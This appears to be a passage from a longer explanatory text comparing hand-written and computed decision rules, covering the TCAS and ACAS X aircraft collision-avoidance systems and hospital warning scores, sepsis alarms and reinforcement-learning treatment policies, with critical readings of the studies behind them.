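In a hypothetical encounter, an airliner flies level at 8,000 feet and another aircraft approaches head-on, level at 8,200 feet. They close at 450 knots, or one nautical mile every eight seconds.

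1. At 5 nautical miles, range tau is 40 seconds and the altitude difference is within 850 feet. The pilots hear "Traffic, traffic".
2. At about 3.1 nautical miles, range tau is 25 seconds and the difference is within 600 feet, so TCAS has to select a resolution advisory.
3. TCAS projects a climb and a descent. It assumes that the pilots react after five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of g to 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the airliner about 460 feet by the closest approach. A climb would take it 260 feet above the other aircraft and a descent 660 feet below, so TCAS selects the descent.
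4. TCAS looks for the mildest downward advisory that gives at least 350 feet of separation. "Do not climb" would leave only 200 feet, so the pilots hear "Descend, descend".

If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the first system to select a direction sends a message that restricts the other system to the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses.

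Suppose the other aircraft is at 8,500 feet. A gap of 500 feet is normal in the United States between an aircraft flying by instruments and one flying visually, but it is within the 600-foot limit, so TCAS warns the pilots not to climb, although neither crew intends to leave its altitude. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that such encounters accounted for 51% of recorded advisories in busy US terminal areas, and that over 80% of advisories came during normal operations.

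A person can work through these four steps on paper, but TCAS as a whole is more complicated, with many further rules for sensor errors, changes of direction and encounters with several aircraft. Engineers can read all of these rules and still struggle to predict what a change will do. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate.

One of those changes followed a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb, but they descended on a controller's instructions and hit an aircraft whose crew was following a TCAS instruction to descend. The logic did not allow the reversal that would have separated them. Another change was made because some pilots had responded to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by climbing or descending faster when they should have reduced their vertical speed. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off,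 level off".

### How ACAS X gets its table

For ACAS X, a computer derives the policy for when to alert from a model of encounters, so engineers don't write those rules by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how this is done.

- The possible states. For vertical advisories, a state consists of the altitude difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are horizontally close. There may be as many as 10 million states.
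- The probability of each next state under each advisory. The model lets the other aircraft accelerate up or down at random and lets pilots respond sooner or later.
- The costs. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, has a very high cost. An advisory has a small one, and strengthening or reversing it costs extra.

The value of advisory a in state s is its expected total cost:

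Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory a′ in that state. Dynamic programming starts at the moment of closest approach, where the model specifies which states are near-collisions, and solves the equation backwards one time step at a time. Kochenderfer and colleagues computed the resulting table, which takes up about 300 megabytes, in about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the exact state is uncertain, so every second ACAS X averages the table's values over the likely states and picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

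The policy can favour waiting, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a near-collision, 1 for an advisory and 10 for a reversal. The other aircraft is at almost the same altitude and could end up above or below.

| | Advise now | Wait a few seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a near-collision | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a reversal | 50% | 0% |
| Expected cost | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

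Waiting has the lower expected penalty here, although it doubles the risk. If the penalty for a near-collision were 10,000, the expected penalty would be 26 for advising now and 41 for waiting. The computed policy delays some advisories in this way, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

To produce the ACAS X table, developers gave a computer probabilities and penalties, and it calculated the best policy for them. Nobody trained the table on recorded flights or by trial and error, so MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a web page from a computing centre, is misleading when it describes the system as using machine learning. The comparison with TCAS is therefore between logic that people wrote and logic computed from a model that people wrote, and it isn't evidence that a neural network trained on flight data would beat TCAS. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance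 Systems*, a review by developers of ACAS X and other researchers, note that deep reinforcement learning has also been tried on this problem but often gives brittle results.

### Collision risk and unnecessary alerts

The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The International Civil Aviation Organization requires a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft without such a system and 0.04 against aircraft with one, according to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022). TCAS meets both limits in the simulations that Katz and colleagues cite, with a ratio of about 0.125 if one aircraft has it and about 0.016 if both have it and both crews respond.

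ACAS X reduced the risk further in its developers' simulations.

| | 2012 study | 2013 study |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio with TCAS | 0.090 | 0.036 |
| Risk ratio with ACAS X | 0.048 | 0.015 |
| Reduction in risk compared with TCAS | 46% | 59% |
| Reduction in alerts | 40% | 50% or 59% |

The 2012 paper also claims a 54% improvement in safety, but the remaining risk is 54% of TCAS's. The 2013 paper gives both figures for alerts, one in the text and the other in the summary table.

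The risk ratio for TCAS in the second study is less than half that in the first, so these figures depend heavily on the simulated encounters and the assumptions about pilots. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) also found that ACAS X was safer than TCAS, but with a wider range of gains. Across several large sets of encounters, ACAS X lowered the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

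Holland and colleagues calculated the 2013 safety figures using millions of encounters generated from a statistical model of US airspace. To measure alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts when aircraft were 500 feet apart by design, and about two-thirds fewer reversals overall.

The replayed encounters probably make ACAS X look better than it is. All of them had triggered a real TCAS advisory, so the comparison leaves out cases in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not. The developers also tuned the costs on the same encounters over nine versions, so a new set would have been a stricter test.

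The tuning was necessary because the first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. The developers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite. An infinite penalty works like a prohibition, so ACAS X still contains some hand-written rules.

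Flight tests provide much weaker evidence on collision risk, because test pilots have to keep a safe distance and real near-collisions are too rare for the tests to measure it. Katz and colleagues report 279 scripted encounters during development and a nine-month evaluation on flights across the United States. These tests exposed performance problems and led to changes in the traffic advisories and in the tracking of other aircraft.

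### Why computing the policy worked here

Collision avoidance suits this method unusually well. An aircraft's motion over the next 30 seconds follows well-known physics, and five variables describe most of what matters for a vertical advisory. Pilots train to respond in a standard way. The designers agree on what counts as a near-collision, so they can assign it a penalty. Unlike influenza, collision avoidance is close to the kind of stable, well-defined situation in which Gigerenzer expects complex algorithms to do best.

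Good records also helped researchers, who built the US encounter model from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. They fitted probabilities for how aircraft start an encounter and how their speeds and courses change from one moment to the next. The amount of data had grown greatly since the first models. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) list one model built from 1,683 encounters and another from 427,367.

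The computed policy did worse than the hand-written one where the model was incomplete. In the 2012 study, ACAS X issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that they had not modelled these approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. The developers later computed a separate table for such approaches, ACAS Xo, which pilots can apply to one chosen aircraft while the ordinary table covers the rest.

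### Readable costs and an unreadable table

An engineer can read every penalty in ACAS X, ask why the penalty for a reversal is ten times the penalty for an advisory, and change it. The policy table has millions of entries, too many for anyone to check one by one. Engineers can plot slices of the table, for instance with both aircraft level, to see where it gives climb or descent advisories. Such plots helped the developers find faults during tuning, but each shows only a small part of the policy.

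Most of the assurance therefore comes from simulation. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated encounters needed to estimate the rate of rare near-collisions. It makes dangerous encounters more common in the simulation, perhaps by a factor of 1,000, and counts each as a thousandth of a case. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways the system could fail, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

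A proof can cover every case that satisfies its assumptions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses of TCAS and ACAS X severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. A guarantee that depends on such restrictions offers little protection when a pilot manoeuvres differently, as one crew did over Überlingen.

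### Compressing the table into neural networks

The versions for unmanned aircraft also issue horizontal advisories, which need seven variables instead of five. If each variable had 20 possible values, the number of states would rise from 3.2 million to 1.28 billion. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's values in much less memory. The training data come from the computed table, not recorded flights.

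Compression introduces a new risk that the network will give the wrong advisory in states between those it was trained on. In 2017 Guy Katz and co-authors tested Reluplex, the verification tool from the Pong comparison, on networks of this kind. Reluplex either finds an input that violates a written property or proves that none exists. Sydney Katz and colleagues give an example of such a property in their 2025 review: if both aircraft are level and the intruder is below, the network must always advise an upward direction.

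Such a proof covers only the properties someone specified, and it can't show that the costs or the encounter model were right. According to the review, this early work helped start the field of neural network verification, which researchers have since extended to other safety-critical systems, and regulators will probably need new procedures before they can certify such networks.

### Adoption by 2026

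RTCA, the US body that writes aviation equipment standards, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. Its current standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, is DO-385A, and the FAA tells manufacturers how to build compliant units in its order TSO-C219. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that US and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. However, TCAS remains the mandated system. Both systems will be in use for years, so ACAS X coordinates with other aircraft using the same messages as TCAS.

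In AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*, Reliable Robotics says it has tested an ACAS X-based system for unmanned aircraft on FAA-contracted flights near airports and passed the data to RTCA's committees.

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. TCAS gave the jet's crew no instruction to manoeuvre because it is designed to suppress such instructions, called resolution advisories, below about 1,000 feet. FlightGlobal quotes Neal Suchy, who runs the FAA's TCAS programme, as saying that ACAS Xa would also have given only a traffic alert because it has similar limits. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, would have alerted the helicopter's crew 73 seconds before the collision.

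The US Congress has since debated what equipment to require. According to AVweb's *Pilot Union, NTSB Chair Push Back on House ALERT Act* (2026), the House's bill has provisions on ACAS Xa and Xr, while the rival ROTOR Act centres on receivers that show pilots the positions broadcast by other aircraft. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that lawmakers have agreed in principle to require these receivers, though Congress still has to approve the agreement. The receivers would give crews more time to see each other, whether their aircraft carried TCAS or ACAS X.

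## Hospital warning scores and learned alarms in use

Hospitals use either point scores written by groups of clinicians or alarms that a computer has fitted to past patients' records. Nobody can compute the best time to raise an alarm from a model of the next few hours, because a sick patient, unlike an aircraft, doesn't follow well-known physics.

The standard score in British hospitals is NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, introduced in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 in 2017. A nurse takes routine measurements and looks up the points for each in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). The table shows the points for an invented patient.

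| Measurement | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

No single value here is extreme, but the total is high. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) calls for an urgent review at a total of 5 or 6, and for a team with critical care skills at 7 or more. A single measurement that scores 3 points also requires a review, even if the total is low. NEWS is therefore a weighted tally with an early exit like that of a fast-and-frugal tree.

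Suppose the nurse now gives this patient oxygen and the saturation rises to 97%. The patient loses one point for saturation but gains two for receiving oxygen, so the nurse's decision to treat raises the total to 7.

The Royal College of Physicians (2017) explains in its NEWS2 report that the designers chose the original NEWS points by analysing hospital data, reviewing existing scores and discussing the options. They then compared NEWS with 33 other scores on almost 200,000 sets of observations, and it did very well. But their main aim was to have every hospital use the same score, so they did not search for the most accurate points.

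### A tree for the coronary care unit

Lee Green and David Mehr worked with doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital who had to decide which patients with suspected heart disease needed the coronary care unit. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997), they report that they gave the doctors cards with charts for looking up each patient's probability of heart disease, and took the cards away every other week. The trial failed because the doctors' decisions improved once the researchers explained the charts, and were about as good in the weeks without cards.

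One explanation is that the doctors had learned which cues mattered and no longer needed the numbers. Green and Mehr turned this idea into a fast-and-frugal tree:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a certain change in the ST segment? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If no, use an ordinary bed.
3. Is any of five other signs present, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If no, use an ordinary bed.

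The tree caught more heart attacks than the doctors had and raised fewer false alarms, and it also did better than the charts. But the data covered only 89 patients, 15 of whom had a heart attack. Even a rule that caught all 15 could, at the 95% confidence level, miss up to 18% of heart attacks in the long run. The result justifies testing the tree on more patients, but it is too weak to show that the tree is safer than the charts.

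### Six scores on the same patients

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger comparison, covering 362,926 stays at seven hospital campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. It tested how well six scores predicted whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within 24 hours. This happened in 4.6% of stays. Three of the scores are proprietary models, and three are point scores that a nurse can add up by hand.

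All results in the table except the AUROC are for the higher of two alarm thresholds. For NEWS, this is a total score of 7. Edelson and colleagues set the thresholds for the other scores to give nearly the same false-alarm rate per observation.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Cases caught | Patients flagged per case caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary | 0.895 | 76% | 3.7 | 11 hours |
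| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 65% | 4.6 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 67% | 4.6 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 47% | 3.7 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 54% | 4.2 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 65% | 5.6 | 5 hours |

eCART, which combines many decision trees, was clearly the best. It caught 1,473 more cases than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer patients. NEWS did better than the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record software that many US hospitals use. At the lower threshold, the Epic index flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS and still caught 370 fewer cases.

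The Rothman Index had almost the same AUROC as NEWS, but NEWS offered a better trade-off between cases caught and patients flagged at the thresholds tested. The Rothman Index at its lower threshold flagged 21% of patients and caught 71% of cases, while NEWS at its higher threshold flagged 14% and caught 67%.

Edelson and colleagues attribute eCART's lead partly to its method and partly to dozens of extra inputs, especially trends. A patient with a long-standing irregular heartbeat and a pulse of 115 gets two NEWS points at every check, whereas a model that uses earlier readings can account for the pulse being stable. The Rothman Index omits the need for extra oxygen, eCART's most important input. The choice of inputs may therefore matter as much as the choice between a points-based score and a learned model.

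The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Edelson has a position at AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and she and Churpek helped develop the model (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*). Second, staff could see the Rothman and Epic scores during care, whereas the researchers calculated the other four scores afterwards. Staff responses may therefore have made some correct Rothman and Epic alarms look false. Results were similar on campuses with and without mobile alerts, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. In two earlier studies at other hospitals, however, the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS.

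### Bedside points chosen by optimisation

A computer can also choose the points of a bedside score. 2HELPS2B estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure, so that staff can decide how long to keep recording the patient's brain waves. Aaron Struck, Berk Ustun and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Five findings, such as an earlier seizure, count for one point each, and brief bursts of rhythmic activity count for two. The total s gives the risk:

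probability of a seizure = 1/(1 + e^(3 − s))

A patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, one with three points 50%, and one with five points 88%.

Jung and colleagues built their bail score by fitting a regression and rounding its weights. The method behind 2HELPS2B instead searches for the best whole-number points, with a penalty for each finding used, much as CORELS penalises each extra rule. Rounding each weight separately can discard useful information. Suppose a regression gives four findings weights of 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and the score may use only 0 or 1 point for each. Rounding keeps the first finding and drops the other three, although their combined weight is 1.2. A direct search would keep all four if that predicted better.

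Optimising the points in NEWS might reduce its gap with eCART, but it can't make up for information that the score doesn't use. A designer could add a point for a rising breathing rate, for example, but this would give the nurse more work.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm from Epic Systems, which also makes the deterioration index, before outsiders had properly tested it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

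The alarm missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find each case. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each one they might otherwise have treated late.

According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which increases false alarms. That can't explain the result, because a higher threshold would have missed even more cases and the AUROC is calculated across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

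In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. The first version was a regression with fixed weights. The second combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version at four health systems after it had gone into use. They set the threshold at each site so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

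| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version performed better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites, but it still raises many false alarms. The number of false alarms per case also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. At Michigan, about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times, so there were 35 alerts for each case that followed within 12 hours.

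The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because the new model is unreliable in that situation. This exclusion removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

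### Why an alarm can fail in another hospital

One cause is how the outcome was defined. A University of Michigan statement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, criticises Epic for using billing codes to define sepsis in the first version of its tool. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so a model trained on the codes partly learns the billing practices of the hospitals that supplied the data.

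The inputs can also reveal what clinicians already suspect. An order for antibiotics is good evidence of infection, but the doctor who placed it doesn't need an alarm. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on the first Epic model using 77,582 stays at Michigan, first with every prediction up to discharge and then without those that came too late to be useful.

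| Predictions included | AUROC | Hit rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that staff suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may come from having less data early in a stay, and some from using each patient's highest score, since patients without sepsis may have more time to reach a high one. Still, the model was of little use when a warning would have been most valuable. A model of this kind is likely to lose accuracy in a hospital where doctors order the same tests earlier, later or for different patients.

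A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, misreads 0.87 as the share of high-risk patients identified. The actual share was 79%, and it fell by more than half when late predictions were excluded. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

The second Epic model was trained on a clinical definition, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes, but even this definition may place the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. The second Epic model's median alarm came 1.9 hours before that onset at Emory and 4.2 hours before it at MetroHealth. The comparison is rough because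 the patients were different, but it suggests that many correct alarms come after a careful doctor would have acted. In practice, doctors often acted later than a careful doctor would have, and the median alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before their first order for antibiotics or tests.

Patients also differ between hospitals. The second model did best at the two sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Cases that develop later, in patients already ill with something else, are harder to recognise. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with the patients, the predictors and the definition of the outcome in an attempt to move a learned score, TREWScore, to a new setting.

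### Do simple scores travel better?

NEWS has the advantage of using measurements that nearly every hospital takes in the same way. Its designers set the points in Britain, but it had an AUROC of 0.83 in Connecticut without adjustment. Staff can also use the same thresholds everywhere, whereas Epic's second sepsis model, even after local tuning, needed a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another to catch the same share of cases.

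But Edelson and colleagues' results for separate campuses don't support a general rule.

| Score | Lowest campus AUROC | Highest campus AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.065 |
| NEWS | 0.784 | 0.870 | 0.086 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.727 | 0.856 | 0.129 |
| Rothman Index | 0.746 | 0.881 | 0.135 |

NEWS's performance varied less across the seven campuses than that of two of the proprietary models, but more than that of eCART, whose worst result was about as good as NEWS's best. All seven campuses belong to one health system, so this is a milder test of how well the tools transfer than using them in another country would be.

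NEWS, too, works poorly for some groups of patients. The Royal College of Physicians advises against using it in pregnancy or for children under 16, and warns that it is unpredictable after some spinal cord injuries. People with certain chronic lung diseases normally have low oxygen levels, so NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for them. Although someone still has to discover such exceptions, a simple score makes them easier to identify and write down.

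### Do the alarms help patients?

An accurate alarm saves no lives if staff ignore it or have already noticed the problem. Randomised trials are the best way to test whether an alarm helps, and the strongest one for a simple rule appeared in 2025. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested an electronic alert in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, switching it on in each ward at a randomly assigned time. The alert used qSOFA, which counts three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Any two signs triggered it. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert, after adjustment for differences between wards and periods.

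A learned alarm called CONCERN also reduced deaths in a trial that Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published in 2025. They randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 stays, and the risk of death was 36% lower in the units with the alarm. That is a surprisingly large effect for a warning, so the trial needs to be repeated elsewhere. CONCERN deliberately learns from signs that nurses are worried, such as extra checks and written comments. Such inputs made the Epic model look better than it was, but they can be useful when an alarm alerts a colleague who doesn't yet share the nurse's concern.

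Both trials compared an alarm with care without it, so they can't show which type of alarm saves more lives.

Smaller randomised trials have mostly measured how fast patients receive treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial at one hospital in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a learned alert, compared with about 60% without it. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested the first Epic model in a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, with alerts sent to both doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Even a model with poor accuracy elsewhere can speed up treatment if someone is assigned to respond to its alerts.

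*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, another 2025 review, reports that TREWS, a learned sepsis alarm developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This evidence for the alarm is weaker than it first appears, because patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response. Doctors may respond faster on quiet shifts, when all care is faster, or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat. The researchers adjusted for many recorded differences but could not adjust for everything.

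The 3.3-point difference is between quick and slow responses to TREWS, so it also doesn't show that TREWS is better than a simple alert. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, one hospital that introduced TREWS already had a rule that fired when a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ failure, but the 3.3-point figure doesn't compare TREWS with that rule.

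Before-and-after studies have a different weakness, because staffing, treatment and patients can change along with the alarm. Aaron Boussina and colleagues (2024) reported that sepsis deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced a neural network. An earlier version of eCART and an alarm at the health care company Kaiser Permanente were also linked to lower mortality. Edelson and colleagues note that patients moved to intensive care sooner after eCART came into use, while the Kaiser study showed no such change in care that could explain the lower mortality.

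### Recommending a treatment

A program that recommends a dose is harder to evaluate than an alarm, because the records show only what happened under the dose the doctor gave. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the best-known example, the "AI Clinician", in 2018. It sorts intensive care patients with sepsis into 750 states and, every four hours, recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The team used reinforcement learning on past records to choose the combination for each state, rewarding survival and penalizing death.

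Komorowski's team estimated that this policy would do better than doctors, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match its advice. They used importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight:

weight = product over all steps of (chance that the new policy gives this dose / chance that doctors gave it)

If the new policy recommends a single dose at each decision, a patient's record gets zero weight when any of the doctor's doses differs from the recommendation. Suppose each patient has ten decisions, and the doctor's dose matches the recommendation 60% of the time, independently at each decision. Only about 0.6% of patients match at all ten, so a database of 10,000 patients leaves about 60 for evaluating the policy.

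The remaining patients may also be unusually healthy. In a hypothetical example, doctors can see which of 1,000 patients are severely ill, but the records don't include this information.

| | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, treated | 400 | 8 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 8 |
| Severe, treated | 190 | 57 |
| Severe, untreated | 10 | 9 |

Of the doctors' patients, 8.2% died. To evaluate the policy "never treat anyone", the method uses the 410 untreated patients, of whom 17 (4.1%) died, so the policy appears to halve mortality. If doctors actually followed it, 90% of severely ill patients would die and overall mortality would be 19.6%.

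Comparing learned policies with a trivial policy, such as choosing treatments at random, is a useful check on the evaluation itself. Zhiyao Luo and colleagues did this in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* (2024), with more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records. The ranking of the learned policies changed with the evaluation method and the definition of the reward, and in some cases random policies scored higher than the learned ones.
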